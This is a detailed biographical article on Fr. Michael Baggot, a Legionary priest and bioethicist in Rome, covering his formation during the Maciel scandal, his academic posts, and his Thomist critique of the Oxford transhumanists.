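# Fr. Michael Baggot LC: priest, bioethicist and Catholic writer on transhumanism and AI

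## How did Michael Baggot become a Legionary priest?

Michael Baggot (born 1985) is an American Catholic priest of the Legionaries of Christ and an associate professor of bioethics at the Pontifical Athenaeum Regina Apostolorum, the congregation's university in Rome. People who follow artificial intelligence tend to come across him as a Catholic commentator on it. In June 2026 he was a guest on the American public radio show On Point for *Why the pope wants to 'disarm' AI*, a broadcast about *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical (a formal teaching letter) on AI and the human person. He also sits on the scholarly advisory board of Magisterium AI, a chatbot that answers questions using Catholic documents.

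His academic field is bioethics, the study of the moral questions that medicine and the life sciences raise. Much of his research concerns transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to far exceed present human limits of body, mind and lifespan. He approaches it from Thomism, the philosophical and theological tradition that began with Thomas Aquinas, in which one judges acts by whether they fulfil human nature.

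He came to this work through a little over nine years of religious training, most of it during the worst crisis in his congregation's history.

### The congregation and its training

The Mexican priest Marcial Maciel founded the Legionaries of Christ in 1941. The Legionaries are priests and men preparing for the priesthood, and they put LC after their names. Their congregation belongs to Regnum Christi, a federation that also includes consecrated women, consecrated laymen and about 36,000 lay members. According to Cardiel (2026), in *Legionaries leader rebuilds vocation after Maciel scandal*, there were 1,327 Legionaries at the end of 2025, and the congregation was present in 23 countries. Education is a large part of the federation's work, with 139 schools and 14 universities.

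The Legionaries of Christ's *Stages of Formation* lays out the fixed stages a man goes through to join. He starts with candidacy, when he gets to know the life without yet living in community with the novices. He then enters the novitiate, ordinarily for two years, to test whether he has a vocation (a call from God to this life) and take on its habits and discipline. If his superiors think him suitable and he freely asks, he makes his first vows, of poverty, chastity and obedience. Later, he makes perpetual vows, which bind for life.

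The rest of the training is mostly study. The Legionaries of Christ's recruiting site gives the usual timetable as one or two years of humanities, three of philosophy in Rome, several years of internship in one of the congregation's works, and three of theology. Near the end, a bishop ordains the man a deacon. A deacon can preach, baptise and assist at the altar, but only a priest can celebrate Mass or hear confessions. He normally serves as a deacon for some months before being ordained a priest.

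### From Virginia to the Legion

Baggot was born in Texas but grew up mostly in Virginia, where his parents, both lapsed Catholics, had moved to be near his grandmother. He was a mild agnostic. He told Kassock in *A young agnostic becomes a priest*, a profile for the Arlington diocese's newspaper, that the beauty of nature and art had persuaded him that a creator existed, but not one with any bearing on his life. He hoped to teach literature, kept finding Catholic references in what he read, and began to study the religion as if it were mythology. He then read the New Testament to find its contradictions and talk a devout school friend out of his faith, but came away impressed by Christ. C. S. Lewis's argument in *Mere Christianity* that Jesus must have been Lord, lunatic or liar brought him closer to Christianity. A Christendom College profile from his student days traced the start of his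 conversion to a taped lecture on St. Augustine that he came across in his mid-teens, and added that he felt drawn to Episcopalianism for a while. Catholic websites and the Catechism persuaded him to become Catholic. He took instruction during his last year of high school and received baptism, confirmation and first Communion at the Easter Vigil on 19 April 2003.

Baggot first thought of becoming a priest within a year, as he described in Regnum Christi's *These things I have spoken to you*, a 2017 autobiographical essay. Praying after Mass as a freshman, he felt an invitation to bring people the Eucharist and the relief of confession, and he knew enough theology to see that both pointed to the priesthood. He then felt revulsion at what he would have to give up. He thought he had already given up a good deal to become a Catholic and would please God best by raising a large family. He set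 the question aside for most of college.

How long he spent at Christendom, a Catholic college in Front Royal, Virginia, is a point on which the records differ. In the Pontifical Athenaeum Regina Apostolorum's *Curriculum vitae docenti*, his CV as a teacher there, the entry for his Christendom degree in philosophy runs from 2003 to 2007. When Christendom College announced his ordination, it too wrote of "his four years". But Kassock has him start at Mary Washington College in Fredericksburg, where he fell in with a lively Catholic campus ministry, and transfer to Christendom as a sophomore. The college's older profile backs her up. It dates from his senior year, draws on an interview with him, and includes a year at a secular school that he left because reading Catholic books in his spare time was not enough. The transfer is almost certainly right, then, and the dates on the CV probably cover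 his whole undergraduate education. (In the same profile he recalls a scene at Christendom from his "freshman year", which may only mean his first year on that campus.)

Augustine and Aquinas had already taught him that a believer could be intellectually serious, and at Christendom he read them at length. Classes stopped at midday for Mass, and he spent the first half hour of each morning in silent prayer. He acted in plays, which he later considered training for preaching, and in his last year served as head resident assistant. Most Saturdays he drove to Washington to pray and speak with families outside a Planned Parenthood clinic. He wrote that this experience made him think harder about the priest as a "doctor of souls". He had not ruled out marriage, and there was a particular woman he might have married.

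He first learned of the Legionaries from a list of recommended orders on the Ratzinger Fan Club, a website devoted to the cardinal who became Pope Benedict XVI. The congregation looked young, international and growing, and it had papal encouragement. He spent a week at its seminary in Cheshire, Connecticut, over the Christmas break of 2006 and liked the men he met, but was not ready to commit. He graduated in 2007 and returned to Cheshire as a candidate in the summer of 2008.

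### The founder's crimes and the reform

Baggot entered the novitiate on 20 September 2008. The class was too big for the house, so in December the superiors sent some of the novices abroad. On the eve of the feast of the Immaculate Conception, the novice instructor asked Baggot in front of the others whether he spoke German. Baggot thought he was joking. By Christmas he was in the novitiate at Bad Münstereifel in Germany, without enough German to ask for the salt. The news about Maciel came a few months later.

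By the time the Vatican's doctrinal office closed its investigation of Maciel in May 2006, at least nine men had accused him of molesting them, Fisher (2006) reported. The office decided against a church trial because of his age and poor health, and told him to give up public ministry for a life of prayer and penance. Officials did not disclose the allegations. According to the text in the National Catholic Register's *Legion of Christ Recommits to Church After Vatican Action*, they also expressed gratitude for the Legionaries' work "independently of the person of the Founder". Maciel died in 2008 without admitting anything. The extent of his deceit became known in 2009, DeSouza (2016) recalled in *LC Priests' Ordinations Heal Rifts*. According to Cardiel, Maciel had abused dozens of minors over several decades and had lived a double life for years.

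Five bishops then inspected the congregation on the pope's behalf, a procedure known as an apostolic visitation. They interviewed more than 1,000 Legionaries and read several hundred written testimonies. In a communiqué on 1 May 2010, the Holy See (2010) concluded that "incontrovertible testimonies" had confirmed Maciel's gravely immoral acts, some of which were crimes. It said he had escaped the consequences for so long partly because he was skilled at building alibis and winning trust and silence from the people around him. Those who doubted him were often discredited and kept at a distance, and others did not want to damage the good that the Legion was doing. The Holy See added that most Legionaries had not known about his life and that many people had sincerely believed the accusations were slander.

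The Holy See gave the Legionaries three tasks. They had to redefine their charism, the spirit and purpose that distinguish a religious order from others. They had to review how superiors used authority, so that it respected consciences. They also had to give young members an adequate formation, because disappointment in the founder could put their vocations in doubt. Benedict XVI promised a personal delegate and a commission to study the constitutions, the congregation's basic law. He also asked the Legionaries to give sincere attention to the victims of the sexual abuse and of the "power system" that Maciel had built.

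Cardinal Velasio De Paolis, the delegate, ordained 31 Legionaries in December 2013. He told them that they bore no personal responsibility for the scandals and had been part of the renewal (Wooden, 2013, *Ordaining 31 Legionaries, cardinal says they are part of order's reform*). Weeks later an extraordinary general chapter, the congregation's highest assembly, elected Eduardo Robles Gil as the new general director. In its *Communiqué of the Legion's General Chapter regarding the path of renewal* (Legionaries of Christ, 2014), the chapter defined the congregation's position on its founder and apologised to those hurt by the congregation's failings.

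The Holy See approved new constitutions that November. Two of the provisions that Vatican Radio (2014) summarised relate directly to the old abuses of authority. One separates what a man confides about his conscience, for instance in confession, from the decisions that superiors make about him. Under the other, each member must discern his vocation for himself and choose it freely. In 2019 the congregation published a report on sexual abuse by its priests since 1941, and it has updated the report every year. Cardiel calls the Legionaries a reference point for transparency in the Church, though her article is largely an interview with their current general director, Carlos Gutiérrez López.

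Almost all of Baggot's training took place during these events. He was a novice when the news broke and when the communiqué appeared, and he made his first vows four months later. He was studying philosophy in Rome when the general chapter met, and had moved on to theology by the time the new constitutions were approved.

### Why he stayed

Baggot explained his decision twice in 2017, in the autobiographical essay and in his interview with Kassock. In the essay he called Maciel's sins "despicable" and wrote that he could hardly understand how a man held up as a model of holiness had committed them. He prayed for the victims, wondered what would become of the congregation, and waited for guidance from the Church, particularly from Benedict XVI. He reasoned that a religious order comes from God, and that St. Francis would have been the first to credit God rather than his own ingenuity with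 the origin of the Franciscans. He told Kassock that God "was the one who called me. Not the founder."

The Holy See had told all Legionaries something similar in May 2010, when it urged them not to lose sight of a vocation that began with Christ's call. Gutiérrez López, who was ordained in 2009, gave Cardiel much the same reason for staying.

The argument works better for one man's vocation than for the institution. A person can believe that God called him whatever the founder did, but the congregation still has to work out which parts of its spirit and habits came from Maciel and should be dropped. Gutiérrez López accepts that it is fair to ask how the charism can be separated from the founder's conduct. He answers that the charism consists in forming apostles and sending them out to evangelise, and that the Legionaries have been discovering this over time. In his essay, Baggot left that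 question to the Church's authorities. Both of Baggot's accounts are also retrospective, from some eight years after the news broke.

### Vows and ordination

Baggot finished his novitiate in Dublin, a stop he leaves out of his essay, and made his first vows on 12 September 2010. The date comes from the Legionaries of Christ's *The deacon's mission is to remind us of the mystery* (2017), which has short biographies of that year's new deacons. He then went straight into his internship, skipping the usual years of humanities and undergraduate philosophy, presumably because he already had a degree.

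He spent the first year in Chicago at the Lumen Institute, one of the works connected with the Legion. There he saw the consequences of the scandal first-hand, and he wrote of learning to face, "with a spirit of reparation", the suffering of people who had trusted Maciel. He also saw Legionaries continuing their work in the sacraments, spiritual direction, schools and camps. He spent one summer in Mexico as an assistant on a course in Spanish language and Hispanic culture for diocesan priests and seminarians. From there he went to Pinecrest Academy in Atlanta, where he taught religion to more than a hundred middle and high school boys in 2011–2012. He would have preferred university students, but he wrote that boys "are incapable of polite boredom", and he valued the instant feedback.

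He moved to Rome in 2012 to study for a licentiate in philosophy (the church degree between the bachelor's and the doctorate) and then to study theology. He began teaching at Regina Apostolorum before he finished. On 13 May 2017, Cardinal Angelo Comastri ordained him a deacon in St. Peter's Basilica, along with five other Legionaries and seven diocesan seminarians.

Cardinal Giuseppe Bertello ordained Baggot a priest on 16 December 2017 at the Basilica of St. Paul Outside the Walls. Kassock gives only the day, but the Legionaries of Christ's *Ministers of the Father's Love and Mercy* (2017), published that same day, confirms the year. Baggot was one of 33 new Legionary priests from 11 countries, and about 3,000 people attended. Robles Gil, the general director elected by the reforming chapter, presented the candidates. Baggot hoped to celebrate his first Mass the next day at the church of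 the Trinity of the Pilgrims in Rome, then return to teaching bioethics and working on his dissertation.

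## What has he studied and taught in Rome?

Baggot had studied at Regina Apostolorum for five years when he became a priest, and he has taught there ever since. According to the course handbook, Ateneo Pontificio Regina Apostolorum's *Programma degli studi 2026-2027* (2026), the Vatican's education office established the Legionaries' university on 15 September 1993 with faculties of theology and philosophy. John Paul II gave it the title "Pontifical" in July 1998, and the definitive decree establishing it followed in September 2004.

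### The faculty of bioethics

The bioethics faculty opened in 2001. That June, *Vatican blesses ethics faculty* (Times Higher Education, 2001) reported the claim that it would be the first in the world. The university expected around 100 students in the first year, about 70 per cent of them lay people. The rector, Paolo Scarafoni, said that bioethics courses already existed but that real specialists needed a full interdisciplinary degree. The article also mentioned the Legionaries' reputation as one of the most conservative movements in Catholicism. The first dean, Gonzalo Miranda, still teaches the general bioethics course.

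The faculty is small. The university's yearbook, *Liber Annualis 2022/2023* (2024), lists 14 bioethics teachers out of 122, compared with 42 in theology. The faculty's statutes, *Statuti della Facoltà di Bioetica* (2025), allow it to award all three church degrees: baccalaureate, licentiate and doctorate. Of these, it now offers only the licentiate and the doctorate. It also offers shorter courses and online master's programmes that it shares with other universities.

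The licentiate takes two years, and the faculty admits graduates in the life and health sciences, philosophy, theology and law. Ateneo Pontificio Regina Apostolorum's *Bioetica* (2026), the faculty's programme for 2026–27, sets out a syllabus covering anatomy and genetics, metaphysics and ethics, criminal and constitutional law, and bioethics, from assisted reproduction to euthanasia. Of the 120 credits, 50 come from a dissertation and final examinations. Students can attend weekly classes in Italian or come to Rome for a few intensive weeks a year, for which they need only English.

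The faculty aims to promote a "culture of life", meaning respect for every human being from conception to natural death, and to teach bioethics in full conformity with the Church's teaching authority. It also expects students to understand and compare the rival schools of thought in the field. Baggot therefore teaches in a place where people argue with secular bioethics at length, but the Church has already settled some of the main answers.

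### His degrees

Before his doctorate, Baggot completed a licentiate in philosophy and, during his first year of theology, a one-year diploma in bioethics. His Regina Apostolorum CV lists no licentiate in bioethics.

| Years | Degree or diploma | University |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2014 | Licentiate in philosophy | Regina Apostolorum |
| 2014–2015 | Diploma in bioethics | Regina Apostolorum |
| 2014–2017 | Bachelor's in theology | Regina Apostolorum |
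| 2017–2021 | Doctorate in bioethics | Regina Apostolorum |
| 2019–2022 | Diploma in university teaching | Francisco de Vitoria |
| 2022–2023 | Licentiate in theology | Angelicum |

The years for the last two are slightly less certain than the rest. The CV lists its dates in a separate column, and these years come from matching dates to degrees in order. An older version of the CV, which he gave to the Pontifical Athenaeum Regina Apostolorum in about 2024, has the same dates in the same order. The Angelicum, the Dominican university in Rome where he took the theology licentiate, confirms in its profile of him that he holds the degree, but the profile doesn't date it or mention the teaching diploma.

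His doctoral thesis assessed the "Oxford transhumanists", his name for Nick Bostrom, Anders Sandberg, Julian Savulescu and their circle, from a Thomist perspective. It won the university's academic excellence award in 2022. While writing it, he trained as a university teacher at Francisco de Vitoria, a Spanish university that helps to run one of the faculty's online master's programmes. Unusually, he took his theology licentiate after his doctorate. The licentiate gave him a higher degree in the subject he teaches at the Angelicum, and it is his only church degree from outside his own congregation's university.

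### What he teaches

His first course at Regina Apostolorum was a philosophy synthesis seminar in 2016, when he was still a theology student. He has taught general ethics in the bioethics faculty since 2018 and moral theology since 2021. Both are preparatory courses for people starting the licentiate, many of whom may be doctors or lawyers with little background in philosophy. In the university's 2023–24 syllabus, *BIOP 2053 Teologia morale* (2023), he plans to cover the parts of moral theology on which bioethics rests. He starts from a definition by Servais Pinckaers, a Dominican whom the syllabus describes as a key figure in the renewal of moral theology. Pinckaers wanted Catholic ethics to return to Aquinas's questions about happiness and virtue after centuries of concentrating on obligations. Baggot likewise lists virtue-centred approaches to moral growth among his specialities.

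His electives follow his own interests more closely. He offered a course on the Oxford transhumanists in 2022 and one on the meaning of climate change and responses to it in 2023–24. From 2023 to 2025 he taught "Bioethical Perspectives on Contemporary Questions of Gender Identity", apparently the course listed in the older CV as "The History and Philosophy of LGBTQ+ perspectives". Ateneo Pontificio Regina Apostolorum's *Bioetica* (2025) lists "Oxford School of Transhumanism" under his name for 2025–26. His two electives for 2026–27 are a seminar on *Black Mirror*, the television series about technology going wrong, and a course on the bioethical challenges of transhumanism that he shares with L. Santos.

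These electives carry one credit each, and the two preparatory courses carry two each. The moral theology syllabus equates two credits with 50 hours of work, including private study. Baggot is publicly known for his work on emerging technologies, but most of what he teaches bioethics students is basic ethics. A student who takes all his courses in the faculty this year will earn six of the 120 credits from him, only one of them from the course on transhumanism.

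He has also taught on the semester in Rome that Christendom College runs for its third-year students. He worked there as resident director in 2007, just after graduating, and returned to teach courses on apologetics (the reasoned defence of the faith) from 2017 to 2022 and moral theology from 2018 to 2021. According to his biographies, he became an adjunct professor there in 2018, so he probably taught the first apologetics class before he had the title. He has also taught every summer since 2017 for the Catholic Worldview Fellowship, a programme for students in Germany and Italy.

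He taught three courses at the Angelicum in 2024–25, on transhumanism and emerging technologies, on grace, and on Rome as a city of saints. He then taught a psychology course in 2025 that takes a Thomist view of human flourishing. The same year, he taught a course at the European University of Rome on the city's history and landmarks, which he knew from guiding visitors around the Vatican Museums in 2016–2017.

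His connection with the Catholic Institute of Technology is less clear. The older CV lists him as teaching introductory courses in moral theology and spiritual theology there in 2025. The newer CV, which runs to May 2025, still describes him as an invited professor at the institute but omits both courses.

### Assistant, aggregato or associate?

Sources from the past few years give Baggot three academic titles. The author note to his 2022 Routledge volume, as reproduced by the bookseller Abbey's, lists him as an assistant professor. Christendom College still used that title when it reported on a podcast he recorded in February 2024. The Angelicum profile and the older CV, both from about 2024, list him as "Professor Aggregato", and the newer CV lists him as an associate professor.

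"Professor Aggregato" and "Associate Professor" are almost certainly the same post in two languages. *Fr. Michael Baggot*, his contributor page on the website of Closer To Truth, an American television series on science and philosophy, has the first title under his name and the second in the opening line of his biography.

"Assistant professor" probably reflects a lower post that he held until 2023 or 2024, although it could be an earlier translation of *aggregato*. The February 2024 article is weak evidence for the date of a promotion, because the college may easily have used an old biography of its graduate. "Associate professor" also suggests a slightly more senior post than *aggregato* does. The university's *Statuti Generali* (2025) cover *ordinari* (full professors) first, then *straordinari*, then *aggregati*. Baggot therefore appears to be two ranks below full professor, whereas an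 American associate professor is normally one rank below.

### The UNESCO Chair and the fellowships

He has done much of his research through the UNESCO Chair in Bioethics and Human Rights, which is a small research and teaching centre rather than a single professorship. Regina Apostolorum's bioethics faculty and the European University of Rome's law faculty support it jointly under an agreement signed with UNESCO in 2009, according to the Chair. Its director, Alberto García Gómez, is also dean of the bioethics faculty, according to the Chair's *Staff and Members*.

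The Chair organises teaching, research and exchanges between universities, especially in developing countries, and its direct partners are in Luanda and Mexico City. Its main areas are neurobioethics (the ethics of brain science), bioethics across religions and cultures, bioethics and art, women's health, and human ecology. It takes UNESCO's Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights as its reference point. Regina Apostolorum describes the approach in *UNESCO Chair in Bioethics and Human Rights* as "a Christian-inspired humanistic bioethics", so Baggot's connection with the Chair does not show that UNESCO endorses his conclusions.

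He became the Chair's correspondent in 2011, while he was an intern in the United States, and kept the job until 2019. He wrote news for its website and articles for *Studia Bioethica*, the university's bioethics journal, including one in 2014 on whether science and faith conflict, from Galileo and Darwin to current bioethical debates, and one in 2016 on Pope Francis and the mass media. He has been a research scholar of the Chair since 2021, working on emerging technologies, and the Routledge volume on human enhancement came out of that work. He also directed the bioethics summer courses of 2022 and 2023, coordinating the speakers and small groups and overseeing the publications that were to follow.

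Two American institutions have since given him research posts. One is a fellowship in "Medical Ethics: Transhumanism and the Body", a programme of the Institute for Advanced Catholic Studies at the University of Southern California. The UNESCO Chair in Bioethics and Human Rights announced the fellowship in an undated notice, and it was on his CV by about 2024. The fellows were to meet in Los Angeles twice a year for two years and work together remotely in between.

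In the autumn semester of 2025, he was a visiting scholar at the Catholic University of America in Washington, according to its Institute for Human Ecology. By then he was speaking regularly about artificial intelligence.

### An example from the intensive care unit

Nearly everything Baggot has published in bioethics concerns technologies that are very new or do not yet exist. The main exception is an article he wrote with two faculty colleagues, Joseph Tham and Louis Melahn, which appeared in *Medicine, Health Care and Philosophy* in January 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic.

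*Withdrawing critical care from patients in a triage situation* (Tham, Melahn and Baggot, 2021) discusses whether doctors may take life-saving equipment from one patient to treat another when a hospital has run out. For example, every ventilator might be in use when a new patient arrives who would probably do better on one than somebody already connected.

The authors approached the question through natural law theory, which derives moral rules from what is good for human beings given the kind of creature they are, and especially through the principle of double effect. This principle covers acts that have both a good effect and a bad one. In its usual form it permits such an act on four conditions:

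- The act is not wrong in itself.
- The person doing it intends only the good effect.
- The bad effect is not the means of bringing about the good one.
- The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

A doctor who stops a useless treatment can meet these conditions even if she foresees that the patient will die soon, because her aim is to spare him a burden that does him no good. The conditions are much harder to meet when the ventilator is working. Disconnecting it doesn't relieve the patient of anything, and the new patient can benefit only because someone else has lost a treatment he needed.

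Tham and his colleagues concluded that doctors may not withdraw life-saving treatment from patients who are still benefiting from it "on the sole grounds that other patients might benefit more". Treatment should stop only if the medical staff judge it futile, burdensome or disproportionate. They have to compare the treatment with the good of the person receiving it and, where they can, take account of the wishes and needs of the patient and his family.

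Supporters of reallocation would reply that this rule can result in more deaths. It also favours whoever fell ill first, which seems a poor reason to decide who lives. Many bioethicists also see no moral difference between withdrawing a treatment and never starting it. If they are right, doctors who may choose between two new patients should be free to choose again later. The disagreement is about whether a doctor has a duty to a patient already in her care that she does not yet have to the one waiting. If she does, the second patient's better prognosis does not remove that duty.

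In practice the two positions are closer than they look. A reallocation policy would disconnect some patients who are getting worse, and once their treatment becomes futile, doctors can stop it by the paper's standard too, which frees the machine. The positions differ over patients who are improving slowly or have a modest but real chance of recovery.

Baggot is the third of three authors, and there is no way to tell how much of the argument is his. He has no clinical background. His CV lists only one health-care job, as a pharmacist's assistant at CVS in 2008, before he entered the novitiate. He draws on philosophy and theology to address questions like this one.

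### His posts in late 2026

Baggot is still on the staff of Regina Apostolorum. The 2026–27 programme scheduled the first sessions of his two preparatory courses for 12–14 November 2026 and the rest for early February 2027.

*Fr. Michael Baggot*, a 2026 speaker biography from the Catholic Information Center in Washington, gives the fullest recent account of his other posts. It lists him as an associate professor at Regina Apostolorum, an invited professor at the Angelicum, a research scholar of the UNESCO Chair and a fellow of the California programme. That two-year fellowship must be over or nearly over. He also sits on the editorial review boards of two journals on the ethics of technology and on the board of advisors of the Center for Technology and Human Dignity at Benedictine College in Kansas. He has been chaplain to the college's students in Italy since 2018.

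The Catholic University post ended recently, according to the biography. His author page at Catholic News Agency still says he is "currently" there, but it is presumably out of date. The Catholic Institute of Technology is no longer listed, so he has probably stopped teaching there.

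## How did he come to write about transhumanism, and what does he argue?

Baggot's CV lists six years of articles and posts before transhumanism appears in a title. After the 2014 article on science and faith, he wrote a dozen short posts for the website of *First Things*, an American religious magazine, between August and December 2016. The Pontifical Athenaeum Regina Apostolorum lists "The Digital Triptych" and "Lectio Divina and the Facebook Newsfeed" among them, but also pieces on clothes, women's ordination and *The Danish Girl*, a film about a transgender painter. In 2017 he co-wrote a chapter on quantum physics and cosmology for a book about technological revolution.

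His first listed talk on the subject was "From Transgenderism to Transhumanism to Transfiguration", for an online Catholic apologetics conference in October 2020, when he was in the fourth year of his doctorate. He called his thesis "Transhumanism, Thomism, and True Perfection". In its subtitle, listed by the Pontifical Athenaeum Regina Apostolorum, he finds both "admirable aspirations" and "lamentable limitations" in the Oxford thinkers, and describes their worldview as technocentric, postmodern, secular and liberal.

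Baggot discussed what led him to transhumanism on Purposeful Lab's podcast *A Catholic Response to Transhumanism* (2025), but the show's summary doesn't give the reason, so his motive here is inferred from the record. One likely source is an older interest in how people separate the self from the body. The summary of a 2024 interview in the Legionaries of Christ's *Transhumanism and Emerging Technologies* mentions philosophies that treat the body as the self's "malleable tool", and connects transhumanism with transgenderism, as his first talk did. His faculty may also have influenced him. In 2017, the year Baggot began his doctorate, Joseph Tham, later his co-author on the triage paper, published an article on resisting the temptation of perfection.

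### Why Oxford

Silicon Valley gets more attention, but Baggot thinks its leading figures rarely engage with transhumanist philosophy as deeply as the Oxford thinkers do. He made this point in a March 2024 essay for the University of Notre Dame's Nanovic Institute, where he introduced three of the Oxford thinkers. Baggot calls Nick Bostrom "the Ratzinger of Transhumanism". Bostrom was the lead author of the *Transhumanist FAQ*, which is something like a catechism for the movement. Anders Sandberg defends morphological freedom, the right to "modify oneself according to one's desires". Julian Savulescu is known for procreative beneficence, the idea that parents should choose the embryo with the best chance of the best life.

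Baggot wrote in the essay that Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and Savulescu's Uehiro Centre were still shaping debate about how to improve future generations. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute less than six weeks later, on 16 April 2024. Savulescu had already moved to Singapore, as Baggot noted. "Oxford transhumanists" now describes a school of thought better than it describes a group of colleagues, but the closure doesn't affect Baggot's argument, which is about ideas.

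### Human nature as the standard

Baggot accepts more of the transhumanist programme than one might expect. *A Thomistic Proposal to Move Beyond the Posthuman and Toward Human Perfection* (Baggot, 2022) sets out the ethical side of his case, starting from the aim Thomists and transhumanists share of continually improving human beings. Max More, a transhumanist philosopher, objects that his movement seeks endless progress rather than a final state of perfection. Baggot replies that Thomists think of virtue in much the same way, as a lifelong task that remains unfinished. He adds that a person still needs an ideal as a guide.

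Baggot bases the ideal on human nature, by which he means what human beings are, not whatever is biologically given or statistically normal. He borrows an illustration from the Thomist philosopher Steven Jensen. Someone who knows what knives and hammers are will praise a knife for being sharp and a hammer for being heavy. In the same way, if most people became short-sighted, clear sight would still be the proper condition of a human eye. Human beings are rational animals, and a change improves them if it helps them live well as rational animals. Baggot argues that without such a standard, nobody can tell whether a change improves people or diminishes them.

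He also thinks the term "posthuman" is a mistake. Bostrom imagines somebody who has just turned 170 and listens to music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to Muzak. Baggot thinks this person would be doing superbly what people already do. He adds a thought experiment from another Thomist, David Oderberg, about an alien called the Glog. It has three heads, twelve tentacles and a spherical body made of clay, but it speaks a language, plans its life and wonders what things mean. Oderberg concludes that it is a rational animal and so belongs, philosophically, to the human species, in which case an enhanced human being certainly does too.

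A biologist would not classify the Glog as *Homo sapiens*, and a transhumanist could accept all of this and still expect enhancement to produce a new biological species. The definition protects moral equality, since enhanced and unenhanced people would have the same rights. Baggot concedes, following the bioethicist Jason Eberl, that the enhanced might not respect those rights. Groups that thought themselves more evolved than others have mistreated them before.

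He judges particular enhancements by two tests from the philosophers Anderson and Tollefsen. An enhancement must promote or protect a basic human good without deliberately damaging another or offering a counterfeit. It must also help the person pursue the good without taking over his choices. A drug that calmed someone's temper while he learned patience could pass, but a device that made him act patiently whatever he chose would fail, because patience is a virtue only in someone who has chosen it.

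Jensen accepts therapy but distrusts enhancement. Baggot thinks this is too restrictive and sides with Nicanor Austriaco, a Catholic bioethicist who defends "therapeutic enhancements". Austriaco's example is LDL cholesterol. The normal range is 70 to 130 mg/dL, but a level of 50 would probably protect the heart better. Lowering a healthy person's level to 50 takes him beyond the norm for the species, but the purpose is still to preserve his health. Austriaco would even allow genetic changes that children inherit, if there is moral certainty that they are safe for the person edited, they carry no grave risks for any offspring, and the procedure respects the dignity of the "conjugal act". That last condition rules out editing embryos made by IVF, the obvious way to make such changes. He also wants the treatments to be as widely available as possible, so that they don't become another advantage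 of the rich.

Most of the steps in this argument come from other Thomists. Baggot mainly puts the steps in order and chooses between the Thomists' views where they disagree.

He also points out where the argument needs more support. Jensen, drawing on the political philosopher Michael Sandel, wants people to receive human nature as a gift. Two secular bioethicists, Arthur Caplan and Peter Singer, object that a gift needs a giver. Baggot agrees with the logic, rejects their atheism, and leaves the case for a Creator outside the article. A reader who doesn't believe in God can accept much of what he says about health and character, but has much less reason to accept that human nature has purposes that people ought to respect.

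### Autonomy, embryos and the body

Baggot criticizes the Oxford thinkers for making autonomy the chief value, and he uses embryo selection as an example. Savulescu encourages parents to use IVF and genetic testing to select for traits that would help a child in almost any life, such as memory, impulse control and empathy. Savulescu claims to be neutral on metaphysical questions, but Baggot answers in the Nanovic Institute essay that anyone willing to discard embryos has already decided that they are not persons. He adds that he knows of no leading Oxford transhumanist eager to protect the embryo's own autonomy.

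He is right about the neutrality, but the charge of inconsistency is weaker. Someone who thinks autonomy belongs to beings capable of making choices can consistently defend it for adults and deny it to embryos. The real disagreement is over the moral status of the embryo, since Baggot's argument works only if embryos count as human beings with full dignity and Savulescu's works only if they don't.

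In a September 2025 explainer in the National Catholic Register's *CNA Explains*, Baggot warned that people who tie the value of life to physical and mental fitness may treat the sick and disabled worse, and may find euthanasia more tempting when their own health declines. He also thought that long-term projects such as space colonisation could distract from poor access to basic health care. He is much more positive about technology that treats patients. He supports gene therapies for sickle cell disease and beta-thalassaemia, and finds it heartening that a Neuralink brain implant lets Noland Arbaugh control a computer by thought. But he worries that putting such implants in millions of healthy people could threaten their mental privacy and let others manipulate their thoughts.

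He completely rejects digital immortality, the hope of surviving death by transferring one's mind to a computer. In *The Daring and Disappointing Dreams of Transhumanism's Secular Eschatology* (Baggot, 2024), published in the theology journal *Nova et Vetera*, he argues that human actions are thoroughly bodily, so detaching a personality from its body would produce "replicas of the dead" rather than allow anyone to survive.

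Max More describes nearly all transhumanists as materialists, physicalists or functionalists. Functionalists think a mind is a pattern of activity that something other than a brain could in principle carry on, so a sufficiently faithful copy might be the person. Baggot thinks the body is part of who the person is, and he finds it paradoxical that a materialist movement is so ready to leave the body behind. But one can doubt that a copy would be the person without believing in a soul. If a computer ran two copies of the same mind, they could not both be the one person who died, and it is hard to see why either would be.

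### The exchange with Sandberg

Baggot publicly raised his objection about values with Sandberg after Sandberg's keynote at a conference in Madrid in 2021. He doesn't name the event, but it was almost certainly the congress on transhumanism at the Universidad Francisco de Vitoria on 17–18 June, where Baggot presented a paper with the same title as his 2022 article. According to the university's *Programa Congreso Razon Abierta*, Sandberg gave the opening lecture, on whether transhumanism and posthumanism were reality or fiction. The organisers, Expanded Reason, counted more than 30 speakers and 250 participants, in person and online.

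The audience was not especially friendly. Miner (2021), in *We are corporeal beings, and without corporeality there is no family*, quoted Sandberg as telling the congress that the fundamental debate was whether people would remain human or lose their human essence. María Lacalle, whose institute organised the event, told Miner that Sandberg's talk of scanning the brain and uploading it to the cloud reflected an unfair understanding of the body.

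Baggot asked which system of values should direct these technologies. Sandberg answered cheerfully that a transhumanist could be a Kantian, a utilitarian, a Nietzschean or a conservative. Having heard about Baggot's research, he added that one could even be a Thomist. Baggot wrote in the Nanovic Institute essay that this confirmed his suspicions. Sandberg had offered no account of human nature or natural law as a basis for choosing between these schools, and Baggot took this as a sign of "moral subjectivism". He feared that commissions deciding on gene editing or brain implants would get no reliable guidance, and that the weak would suffer for it. The only account of the conversation is Baggot's, written almost three years later.

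Sandberg's answer, as Baggot reports it, doesn't show subjectivism, the view that moral claims depend on the attitudes of whoever makes them. Kantians generally reject that view, as do most utilitarians and certainly Thomists. Sandberg was saying that people with different moral theories can support the same programme, which is true of most programmes. The UNESCO declaration that guides Baggot's research centre is an agreement between governments whose citizens hold very different beliefs about where morality comes from, and Baggot presumably doesn't think that makes it subjectivist.

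Procreative beneficence also fits the charge poorly. Savulescu makes a substantial claim about what is good when he says that some lives are likely to go better than others and that parents have reason to choose accordingly. Among other defenders of transhumanism, Baima, a philosopher at Florida Atlantic University, and a co-author compare the wish to become posthuman with the ancient ideal of becoming as much like the gods as possible. Morphological freedom comes closer to what Baggot has in mind, because it refers to a person's desires. But one can defend someone's right to alter his body and still think he is making a bad choice.

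Part of the objection still holds, since there is good reason to call transhumanism incomplete as an ethics. If a Kantian and a utilitarian transhumanist disagree about whether to pay poor people to test a risky implant, being transhumanists won't help them settle it. And if the movement's only shared principle is freedom of choice, people with money and power will probably do most of the choosing.

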